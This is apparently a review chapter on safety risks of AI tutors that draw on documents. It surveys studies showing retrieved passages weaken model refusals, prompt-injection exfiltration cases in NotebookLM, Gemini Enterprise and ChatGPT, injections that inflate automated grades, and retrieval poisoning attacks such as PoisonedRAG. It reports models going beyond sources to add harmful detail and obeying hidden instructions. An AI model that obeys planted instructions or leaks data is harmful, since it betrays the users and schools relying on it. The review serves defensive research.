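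An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless passages and noticed that the model sometimes put information from a passage to harmful use. It turned a passage on how police use GPS trackers to follow fleeing cars into advice on how to escape, and it used an article on why people deny climate change to write a speech denying it. A filter would be unlikely to remove either text because both are harmless.

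In the other behaviour, the model added dangerous details from its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the passages. A general habit of ignoring instructions does not fully explain this. When the researchers gave Llama-3-8B harmless trivia questions with randomly chosen passages, it answered only 0.3% correctly, so it was hardly using its own knowledge. Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly in the same test. A developer who tests a model only with harmless questions could therefore miss that it goes beyond its sources when answering harmful ones.

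An and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause, because it mostly teaches models to refuse questions that arrive without documents. Summarising sources is a different task, and a model doing it may give more weight to being helpful than to being safe. Chu and colleagues explained harmful translations in a similar way. An and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the models' internal workings or training data to test it.

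Gemma-7B's low rate with documents was misleading because the model was bad at using them. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it got only 42.5% right, while the other ten models each got at least 63.6%. It also refused 22.2% of these questions, often because it wrongly classified the passages as irrelevant. Such a model could become more dangerous if its developer improved its ability to use documents.

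The results also depend on Llama Guard 2, which agreed with a second classifier on 85% of the answers it labelled. An answer that discusses crime in detail without helping anyone commit one is harder to label correctly than an outright refusal. Mistakes may therefore have inflated the rate of unsafe answers more with documents than without them. In some of the 16 categories, whether an answer is harmful also depends on the product. As An and colleagues acknowledge, a legal research tool that answers a question about a statute is working as intended, even if the benchmark counts the answer as unlicensed legal advice.

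### Separating the answer from the topic

In An and colleagues' experiment, the retriever determined how much help each question's passages offered. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the retriever and supplied the documents themselves, under four conditions:

- no documents;
- a Wikipedia article that contains the answer, at least in part;
- articles on the same topic that do not contain the answer;
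- randomly chosen articles on harmless subjects, such as bird eggs.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer. This produced 987 questions, and the researchers chose a balanced set of 346 covering 20 kinds of harm. Another model checked whether the documents for each question answered it. The article meant to answer each question did so fully for 58% of the questions and partly for the rest, while other articles on the same topic answered none. When the prompt included documents, the models being tested had to answer only from them.

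The researchers tested five open models, which anyone can download and run. They first measured how well each model could use documents to answer harmless questions from MIRAGE, a public benchmark. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers to both kinds of question. In the "mixed" condition, the documents included distracting material and limited useful evidence.

| Model | Harmful: no documents | Harmful: answer present | Harmful: same topic | Harmful: random | Harmless: no documents | Harmless: answer present | Harmless: mixed |
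|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 90.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 87.8 | 20.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 84.4 | 28.3 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 91.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 82.4 | 24.1 |

All five models used documents well on harmless questions, so the poor reading that made Gemma-7B look safe cannot explain their refusals. Correct answers to harmful questions roughly tripled or more when the documents contained the answer. Ministral then answered 90.7% of them correctly, more than on harmless questions. Llama and Phi still gave no correct answer to more than half, so a model can use documents well and still withhold harmful information they contain.

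Someone can create the same condition on purpose by adding the missing answer to the source documents. *Pandora* (Deng et al., 2024) had already reported that poisoned knowledge files could get customised versions of ChatGPT past their safeguards.

With same-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave fewer correct answers than with no documents, probably because the prompt restricted them to articles that didn't contain the answers. Phi and Qwen gave more, by 2.3 and 1.4 percentage points. The extra correct answers presumably came from the models' own knowledge, as in An and colleagues' second behaviour. However, the increases are small, and the researchers ran the benchmark only once.

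### Correct answers, harmful answers and refusals

In this benchmark, an answer is correct if it conveys the specific information in a reference answer, such as a name or a technique. Indira Saravanan and Fraser judged harm separately, by running three guardrails on every response and counting it as harmful if at least two flagged it. They counted fewer responses as harmful than as accurate. When they looked for the reason, they found accurate responses that the guardrails probably should have flagged, typically about historical events and nonviolent crimes. In other responses, the model said that the information was for educational purposes only and then gave the techniques in detail. Some of the measured harm rates are therefore probably too low.

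The three guardrails also differed in which responses they flagged as harmful. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 23.0% of the responses about financial crimes, while Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.8%. But ShieldGemma flagged the largest share of responses about explosives. If a school tested its tutor with only one guardrail, its view of which subjects were risky could depend heavily on which one it chose. The broad pattern across the four conditions was similar with all three.

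Every model's responses were judged most harmful when the articles contained the answer. Questions about explosives, drugs, terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical and radiological weapons were among those with the largest increases, perhaps because the articles supplied technical details that the models needed. Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm, which is especially worrying for a product that children use.

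With same-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral went back to answering harmful questions at roughly the same rate as without documents, or a lower one. Phi's rate rose slightly from a low level, and Qwen's rose clearly. When asked about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen refused if it had no documents. With same-topic articles, it said that they lacked the information but then described what to do anyway. With random articles, it said only that the information was missing.

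Every model was safest with random documents, but many of these refusals are weak evidence that its guardrails work. Phi refused one question about causing fatal car crashes because the request was harmful, but when given random documents, it refused the same question because the documents were about gardening. The second refusal might disappear once a retriever found a better document or the student uploaded one. Refusals are more informative when the documents contain the answer, because the model can't be refusing for lack of information.

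Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore had a language model sort refusals by the reason given. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with same-topic articles and even more common with random ones. Human labels matched the model's about 85% of the time. Most disagreements were over responses that began like refusals but then gave substantive answers. People did not count these as refusals.

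### Is it the topic or the length of the text?

If harmless documents sometimes weaken refusals, the cause could be either their subject or the extra text. Safety training may work best on short prompts, so a long document on any subject might weaken its effect. An and colleagues found that a single passage could change a model's behaviour and that more passages tended to make it worse. But every added passage was also about the subject of the question, so this result doesn't show whether the subject or the extra text was responsible.

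RAG-Safety-Bench does separate them by using random articles, which made the models safer. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with real web pages. It paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 pages and rated each page from 1 if it opposed the request to 5 if it directly helped with it. Eight open models fetched a page and then responded, and GPT-4o scored each response from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance.

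Without a page, the models averaged 1.80. They averaged 2.91 with the most helpful pages and 2.25 with pages that opposed the request, such as safety warnings and fact-checks. When the researchers replaced all the relevant pages with unrelated ones, the average was 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. In one case, Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat until it read a workplace safety page on how to respond to one. It then wrote a detailed threat and added a note that making such threats is illegal.

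Nawal and colleagues looked for the cause in two Qwen models by measuring the probability that a response would open with a refusal. For the 14-billion-parameter model, that probability was 0.92 without a page and 0.30 with a relevant page that opposed the request. When they replaced the page's words about the dangerous subject with neutral ones but kept the warnings, the probability rose to 0.81. An unrelated page of the same length gave 0.79. The words about the subject therefore seem to have caused most of the drop, while length had a much smaller effect. However, the reported sample sizes are inconsistent. The paper reports using 50 requests per model on which an opposing page had raised the score, but elsewhere it reports only 26 and 28 such requests in the samples used for this test.

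The harmful details often came from the model's own knowledge. When opposing pages raised the harm score, nearly nine in ten three-word sequences in the responses did not appear on the page. The responses also tended to resemble the same model's answers to the request when it had no page and the researchers had disabled its refusals. Nawal and colleagues conclude that a page about a dangerous subject can bring out knowledge the model would otherwise withhold, even if the page argues against using it.

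A grounded tutor designed like LearnLM-Tutor can't refuse a harmful question as off topic when the lesson covers its subject. If Nawal and colleagues are right, the same lesson can also make the tutor less likely to refuse the question as harmful. Cutting pages into chunks doesn't necessarily help, because a retriever picks the chunks closest to the request. When Nawal and colleagues returned only the best-matching chunks, the models still scored 0.88 higher than without documents.

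### Why the studies disagree about harmless documents

The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. Three models appear in both 2026 studies. Qwen-2.5-7B became more harmful with same-topic articles in RAG-Safety-Bench, and its score rose by 0.93 with opposing pages in Nawal and colleagues' test. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed no increase in harm with same-topic articles. With opposing pages, their scores changed by only 0.17 and −0.05, and neither change was statistically reliable.

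Four of the eight models Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. With opposing pages, these four rose by about 0.70 on average and the other four by about 0.20. The Qwen models therefore account for much of the overall average rise of 0.45, and a study with a different mix of models could have found a much weaker effect.

But the choice of models can't explain everything. Gemma-3-12B's score rose from 2.02 without a page to 2.61 with pages neutral towards the request, while same-topic articles in RAG-Safety-Bench had no such effect on it. This may be because Nawal and colleagues rated pages for relevance and attitude but did not exclude pages that contained part of the answer. The prompts also differed. Nawal and colleagues asked the models to carry out the request "based on" the page, which leaves more room for outside knowledge than an instruction to use only the documents.

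The questions explain the difference between An and colleagues' results and RAG-Safety-Bench's better than the prompts do, because both studies gave models nearly the same instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues included open-ended requests, such as writing a guide or a speech, which a model can fulfill using almost any text on the subject. Most RAG-Safety-Bench questions are about particular facts or procedures, and if the documents don't contain them, the natural response is to say so.

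Retrieval may also have mattered, because "harmless documents on the same topic" could mean different things in the two studies. An and colleagues' retriever searched millions of passages for those closest to the wording of each question. Their study counted passages as harmless if they gave no harmful answer, although they could still contain useful pieces of one. In RAG-Safety-Bench, some of the same-topic articles were only loosely related to the question, such as one on blast walls for a question about a roadside bomb.

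The models also had different rates of unsafe answers without documents. Llama-3-8B's rate was so low that it had almost no room to fall. Zephyr-7B, whose developers had removed its safety training, started at 38.5% and fell slightly with harmless passages. Gemma-7B's rate also fell, probably because of its poor reading comprehension. An and colleagues' results therefore don't support a rule that harmless documents always make a model less safe.

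Differences in judging methods probably explain less of the disagreement between studies. A five-point score picks up partial compliance that a safe-or-unsafe label misses, which may help explain why Nawal and colleagues found effects in so many models. But RAG-Safety-Bench found similar trends with three quite different guardrails, and the studies' results for answer-bearing documents agree even though their judges differed. The evidence suggests that harmless documents can seriously weaken refusals in some models, especially Qwen 2.5, and do little in others. A developer can't tell by testing without documents which kind of model it has.

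### Models that search for themselves

A search agent is a model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and can search again before it answers. Its choices affect which documents it sees, so a harmful request can shape the search as well as the answer.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared models working alone, with simple retrieval and as search agents. With simple retrieval, the software always searched a copy of Wikipedia using the user's words. On the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public test set, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 14.3% when working alone, 51.0% with simple retrieval and 27.3% as an agent. The agent gave fewer harmful responses than the model with simple retrieval because it could decide not to search. The agent's rate rose to 36.3% after training that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions.

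One exception was Qwen-2.5-14B, which gave harmful responses to 8.8% of the same requests alone and 7.9% as an agent, though simple retrieval still raised its rate to 17.3%. The safest model tested, a version of Mistral NeMo, went from 1.9% alone to 11.2% as an agent. Requests that used tricks such as role-play to get past refusals already succeeded 81.7% of the time against Qwen-2.5-7B alone, so searching could add little.

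Agents that wrote unsafe search queries also tended to give harmful answers. This correlation doesn't prove that the queries caused the harmful answers, because a model already inclined to help with a harmful request may do both. Removing unsafe documents from the search results hardly helped, lowering the factually trained agent's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.3% to 35.2%. This fits An and colleagues' finding that most unsafe answers followed harmless passages.

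Zhan and colleagues then trained agents on factual questions and harmful requests together, rewarding safe, helpful answers and penalizing unsafe queries. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT fell to 0.2%, and it answered factual questions about as well as before. It learned to search less when a request was harmful, using search on 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% after factual training alone. The 3-billion-parameter agent also improved but still gave harmful responses to 15.0% of the requests. Retrieval doesn't have to make a model unsafe, but a company has to train the model for the setting where it will be used.

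When a model fetches a page can also affect how harmful its responses are. Responses were on average 0.22 points more harmful when the model fetched the page to carry out a harmful request than when it had fetched the page earlier, for an innocent request. Nawal and colleagues think a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it. A tutor with a fixed lesson resembles the safer arrangement, because the lesson is in the prompt before the student asks anything. But even with pages fetched in advance, the average score was 2.44, compared with 1.80 for no page.

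Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim about documents in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, reporting that four small open models and GPT-4o-mini in most cases refused fewer harmful and prejudiced requests when given access to Wikipedia or the web. Without added safety prompts, agents built on Llama 3.2 refused between 45% and 50% of requests on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A version of Llama 3.2 deliberately altered to refuse less still refused 74% without retrieval. Prompting the agents to consider safety reversed some of the drop in refusals, but usually not all of it.

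Yu and colleagues conclude that the drop in refusals is largely independent of what the model retrieves. They found that a single document lowered refusals almost as much as many did, and that a more accurate search made no consistent difference. This is good evidence that the number of documents and the accuracy of the search matter little, although they ran these tests on only one small Llama model. They can't rule out an effect of the topic, because the agents always searched for material related to the request. Yu and colleagues never replaced the results with unrelated pages, as Nawal and colleagues later did.

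The instructions that come with a search tool are another possible cause. Yu and colleagues suggest that an order to search and answer may make the model focus on finishing the task instead of judging the request. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Nawal and colleagues' models mostly kept refusing when they used the same tool with unrelated pages.

### Results on commercial models

Commercial models show the same effect, but its size varies widely. In An and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to about 12.8% when the models were given passages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to about 1.0%. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, refused 96% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, a public test set, but 85% to 89% when it ran as an agent without safety prompts, depending on the software and where it searched. On harmful requests from SafeArena, a test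 for web agents, its refusals fell from 75% to between 57% and 68%.

Nawal and colleagues tested six models that they class as closed, leaving out copyright requests. Pages that opposed the request raised the average score by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and between 0.07 and 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. Without a page, Claude scored 1.00, which means it refused every request. An average rise of 0.07 could come from 7 in 100 responses moving up by one point, or from fewer than 2 in 100 changing from refusal to full compliance. The average alone doesn't show which happened, and the second would be more serious for a product with millions of users.

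None of these five studies tested a 2026 commercial flagship model, so they cannot show how large the effect is in the products that schools now use. Those products may also have filters and system instructions that the researchers' setups lacked. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out because sending harmful questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and might have got the researchers banned. They have asked researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

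## What can instructions hidden in course material do?

An instruction hidden in course material can make an AI tutor misbehave even when a student asks only for a summary of chapter three. Unlike a harmful question, that request contains nothing for the tutor to recognise and refuse.

### How a model mistakes text for an order

The model receives the system instructions and the lesson as one sequence of tokens, and only training teaches it to treat them differently. The software can put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. So if the training fails in a particular case, nothing else in the model stops it from acting on an instruction in the lesson.

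Course material makes the distinction especially hard because it is full of legitimate instructions, such as "solve these five equations" or "rewrite this paragraph in the past tense." Students may want the tutor's help with these exercises, so the tutor can't ignore every instruction in its sources. It has to determine who each one is meant for and whether the student wants it carried out.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of the problem and named it indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They argued that when an application fetches text from elsewhere, reading an untrusted document is like running an unknown program. They tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the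 web page open beside it in the browser, and text hidden from the user on that page could change its behaviour.

Those models are obsolete, but the paper's list of threats still fits later cases. An injected instruction can make a model pass on private information, promote a fraudulent site, spread the instruction to other users, give a slanted summary or stop working properly. A tutor that can only write text to one student faces fewer of these threats than an assistant that can search files and send email. Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker may only have to state a goal, because the model can generate the persuasive text without further instructions.

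A document can carry an injection without breaking any content rule. A filter that looks for violence or weapons, for example, would not flag a polite request to recommend a certain revision website. The victim is often different as well. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the user supplied a harmful text and received a version of it. With an injection, the person who opens the document may lose private notes or get a false answer.

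### How private text leaves through an image

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how this could happen in Google's NotebookLM. In Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, he describes a company's customer list in which one customer wrote her own description. Many organisations hold records partly written by outsiders, and an employee who uploads one is likely to think of it as the organisation's own document.

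When the user asked about that customer, her description entered the prompt and the model followed the instructions in it. It wrote a reply linking to an image on a server Rehberger controlled, and it put another customer's email address and code into the link. The chat page loaded the image automatically, without the user clicking anything. To request the image, the browser had to send the whole link, including the private details, to the server.

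In a second test, Rehberger uploaded a separate file of internal sales figures, and the instruction in the customer list extracted numbers from that too. One bad source could expose everything else in the notebook. Rehberger added that an attacker could make the model invent rows or omit real ones, which would harm the user without leaking any data. A similar leak could happen in a school if a teacher uploaded a sign-up sheet, on which each pupil had filled in a line, alongside confidential notes on pupils' learning difficulties.

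Rehberger reported the flaw to Google on December 4, 2023, and published it 132 days later, when Google had confirmed it but not fixed it. Within days, a fix addressed the leak through images. Willison's *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* dates the fix to April 18, 2024. Rehberger had recommended blocking images and clickable links to arbitrary sites because he knew of no safe way to prevent the injection itself. Blocking the leak protects the private text, but hidden instructions may still change the answer.

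The later GeminiJack flaw worked the same way in a workplace product, Gemini Enterprise, but the victim didn't have to upload the bad document. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that an attacker could share a document with an employee, or send an email or a calendar invitation. If the employee later made a search that retrieved the planted text, the model also carried out the attacker's search and sent the results out in the address of an image. The attack could expose everything the search tool could read, including email, calendars and documents, rather than just one notebook.

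Noma Labs, the security group that found the flaw, reported it in June 2025 and worked with Google to resolve it by November. Noma says the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content, but Google hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't judge how general the fix is.

ChatGPT had a similar weakness. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Schneier (2025) describes how a researcher named Bargury hid tiny white text in what looked like a document on company meeting policies. When the user asked for a meeting summary, the model instead searched the user's Google Drive for access keys and sent them out through an image link. SC Media lists related flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack's AI assistant.

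Researchers demonstrated all these leaks in general or workplace products, and none of these accounts describes a theft from a real user. The leaks are still relevant to schools because teachers can share NotebookLM notebooks with whole classes. A tutor that answers from one fixed lesson and can't load outside images gives an attacker much less opportunity.

### When the student's answer contains the instruction

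Some schools use language models to mark work. The student's answer is then the grounding material, and the student has an obvious reason to hide instructions in it. If the model follows them, classmates look worse by comparison and the teacher gets a false picture of what the class has learned.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, tested five models as graders on 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. They assumed that a student would not know the marking guide or which model did the marking, and would have to use the same added text for every question. They tried three kinds of attack:

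- hand-written text telling the grader to ignore its marking guide or change its task;
- text that a second model wrote and repeatedly revised, using the marks it earned on practice questions;
- a long series of invented marking examples in which every answer, good or bad, received full marks.

An attack counted as successful if the answer's mark rose at all. With no added defence, the average success rate was 56.9%. Hand-written text raised the mark of every answer graded by Llama-3.1-8B, by an average of 40% to 83% of the full scale, depending on the question set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, with success rates below 10% for the first two kinds of attack on every set.

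The invented examples worked best overall, and Claude was vulnerable to them too. They may contain no command, since the grader just continues the pattern of generous marking, so a defence that looks only for commands would miss them. But the attack used 32 examples, and a teacher who opened the submission would probably notice them. The automatically revised text did worse overall than the hand-written text. Li and colleagues think this is because a mark alone doesn't show the attacking model why an attempt failed.

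They then tried two defences: a warning in the grader's instructions and a guardrail that checked answers before marking. The table gives the percentage of attacked answers whose marks still rose, using PIGuard, the better guardrail.

| Grader | Hand-written text, with warning | Hand-written text, with PIGuard | Invented examples, with warning | Invented examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
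| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 | 6.3 | 72.8 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3 | 22.2 | 56.3 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 40.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 4.1 | 84.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9 | 7.0 | 72.7 | 18.2 |

The warning is easy to add and changed the marks of ordinary answers by less than 1%. But far too many attacks still succeeded against most graders. The warning's position seems to matter. The researchers measured attention in Qwen3-4B, meaning the weight the model gives to each part of its input as it writes. A notice before the student's answer, saying that what followed was data, cut attention to the injected text by 54.5%. Warnings placed after the answer cut it by about 28% and 32%.

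The guardrail did much better, but the comparison overstates its benefit because Li and colleagues gave every answer it caught the mark that the answer would have earned without the added text. A school would have to remove the text or mark the work by hand, and also deal with false accusations. On hand-written attacks, PIGuard caught 93.9% of the attacked answers, and 99.6% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that about half the answers in the test were attacks. If only 10 students in 1,000 cheated, the same guardrail would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about four honest ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A teacher should therefore check flagged work before anyone treats it as cheating.

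High-stakes exams are exposed to the same attack. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports an experiment on essays marked out of 27, in which an injected instruction raised scores by 6.43 points on average, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. The grader used a simple prompt with no protection, so the gains reflect that lack of protection more than what a well-built system would allow. According to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, some researchers hid requests for glowing reviews in their manuscripts in case a reviewer used a chatbot to read them.

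### Teachers who set the trap themselves

Teachers use the same mechanism to catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply. The teacher hides an instruction in the assignment, such as one to mention an odd detail, and checks the submitted work for signs that it was followed. The Decoder's *Teachers discuss smart ways to catch AI-generated homework* describes an English teacher who put one in slightly smaller print under a creative writing task.

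Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, built a tool that hides instructions in assignments using characters that screens don't display. They submitted four assignments three times each to 13 model configurations and looked for a fixed signature in the replies. Six configurations never produced the signature, probably because the software had removed the invisible characters or the model read the instruction and didn't follow it. Hosted chat products such as Claude and Gemini were among the most reliable at producing it.

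Aiersilan and colleagues did not test the tool on students' work, so its accuracy in a classroom is unknown. A signature in a submission is strong circumstantial evidence of copying, but a missing signature doesn't rule copying out, since a student can retype the question without the hidden text. The method can also flag honest students. One teacher who promoted it told Newsweek that a student who notices the hidden text might take it for part of the assignment. A blind student's screen reader might also read white text aloud with the rest. Aiersilan and colleagues recommend telling students about the hidden text, and their tool always adds a request for the chatbot to remind the student about honest work.

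The trap works only if chatbots obey a teacher's invisible instructions, and a chatbot that does so may also obey a stranger's. If developers train the model to ignore both, students will be safer, but the trap will no longer work.

### How often current models give way

A model's rate of resistance to attacks means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for its July 2026 system card with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan. People had devised the attacks in a follow-up to a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

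In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that also uses 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's best and worst results, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi. The table combines these results with Anthropic's.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported |
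|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | December 2026 |

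The July and December tests may not have used identical attacks, so small differences between the two groups are not meaningful. The gap between 2% and 94% is too large to dismiss for that reason. A school that builds a tutor on a freely downloadable model to save money could be choosing one on which attacks almost always succeed within 15 attempts.

Successes also seem to cluster. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Some scenarios are evidently much easier to break than others. The average rate is a poor guide to what happens when a thousand students open the same document, because the instructions in it may work in many of their sessions or in almost none.

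A fixed set of attacks also can't show what happens when an attacker adapts. Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practised against earlier models on the same 40 coding scenarios, and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Checks on incoming text reduced the 13 to four. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack succeeded when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to break, as Anthropic points out, so the 13 scenarios probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user.

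TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, whereas Luna did much worse than Sol on Gray Swan's attacks. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction, so a model can resist a hostile user well and still be more vulnerable to a hostile file.

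The most pessimistic recent result comes from *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), by the safety company Alice. It tested eight leading models on 147 hostile workplace scenarios, and every model failed most of them. Alice has a commercial interest in the problem, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have one in good scores. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the 2% figure holds wherever someone uses a model.

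Gray Swan's scenarios in the July test also measured whether a model could be led to take irreversible actions, such as leaking private data, deleting files or spending money. A tutor can fail in less obvious ways, by recommending a poor website or leaving one side out of a summary, and Gray Swan's scores don't measure how often that happens. In the grading tests, which are closer to this kind of failure, even Claude often gave higher marks after reading the invented examples. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

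## How does a planted document reach a learner's question?

An outsider who can't add a file to a student's session may still be able to plant a document in a source the tutor searches, such as an open wiki, a shared course folder or the public web. To affect an answer, the document has to rank high enough for the retriever to return it and then change what the model writes. Hidden instructions can change the answer, but a plain false statement can be enough.

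### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Let q be the question, D the corpus and p the planted document. The retriever gives every passage d a similarity score s(q, d) and returns the k passages with the highest scores. If t is the k-th highest score among the honest passages in D, a single planted document meets the retrieval condition when

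s(q, p) > t.

Now let R be the k passages that the retriever returns once p is in the corpus, and let a* be the answer the attacker wants. The generation condition is

Model(q, R) = a*.

An attacker who can't see the rest of the corpus can't know which other passages will be retrieved with the planted one. Zou and colleagues therefore required only that the model give the attacker's chosen answer when the planted passage is the only one it reads. A passage that passes this test can still fail in use if the honest passages retrieved with it contradict it.

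In an invented example, a student asks a biology tutor at what temperature the enzyme amylase works best. The tutor retrieves three passages (k = 3), and someone has planted a page that gives the wrong temperature. The table shows the scores for two wordings of the question.

| Passage | Score, first wording | Score, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook page on enzymes | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Planted page | 0.78 | 0.69 |
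| Teacher's revision notes | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Encyclopedia article on amylase | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Worksheet on digestion | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With the first wording, the third-highest score among the honest pages is 0.71. The planted page scores higher, takes second place and pushes out the encyclopedia article, so the model reads one page with the wrong temperature and two that disagree with it. With the second wording, the planted page scores below the required 0.73 and has no effect, however persuasive it is. If the attacker had planted three pages scoring 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76, two of them would have made the top three with the textbook page under the first wording, and the teacher's notes would have dropped out as well.

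The threshold t depends on how many good passages the corpus has on the question's subject. A huge collection with almost nothing on amylase would be easier to poison for this question than a small one with several good pages on it.

### PoisonedRAG and its five documents

Zou and colleagues took 100 short factual questions from each of three public question sets. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts supporting it in the corpus. The attacker knew the question but couldn't see the corpus or use the model that would answer. The black-box attack, in which the attacker also knew nothing about the retriever, succeeded on 88% to 99% of the questions across eight now-obsolete models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and versions of Llama 2. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters, as in the white-box version, made little difference to most results.

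Simpler attacks showed why both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, one of the three sets, texts that only repeated the question filled the top five places but produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time. Texts that argued for the wrong answer, with nothing added to match the question, took about half of those places and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, another of the sets, the same kind of text ranked well and produced the wrong answer every time.

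The retriever in these tests also returned five passages, as many as the attacker had planted. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the passages the model read were planted, so it usually had no genuine evidence to compare them with. The high success rates therefore mostly show how a model answers when every passage it reads supports the same false claim. When the retriever returned 50 passages for HotpotQA, about a tenth of them planted, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high given that the other 45 passages were genuine.

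The attack also worked in a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, succeeding on 94% to 100% of the questions. Against an agent that ran its own searches, it succeeded on 52% to 72%. Planted texts turned up for only three of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers, so a teacher's spot checks would probably miss the attack.

### ToxicRAG and its single document

Planting five texts for every question takes a lot of access. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cut the number to one, and *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses only one. The *ToxicRAG* document presents the wrong answer as a recent correction of what people used to believe and backs it with invented events and authorities. The attacker knows the question but has no information about the retriever or the model. The researchers tested the attack on four small models: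 Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

The next table sets the results beside those of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack. Each range covers all the models tested.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG: honest passages | PoisonedRAG: success with five planted texts per question | ToxicRAG: honest passages | ToxicRAG: success with one planted text per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 115–127 | 86–91% |
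| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 200 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 9,139 | 61–63% |

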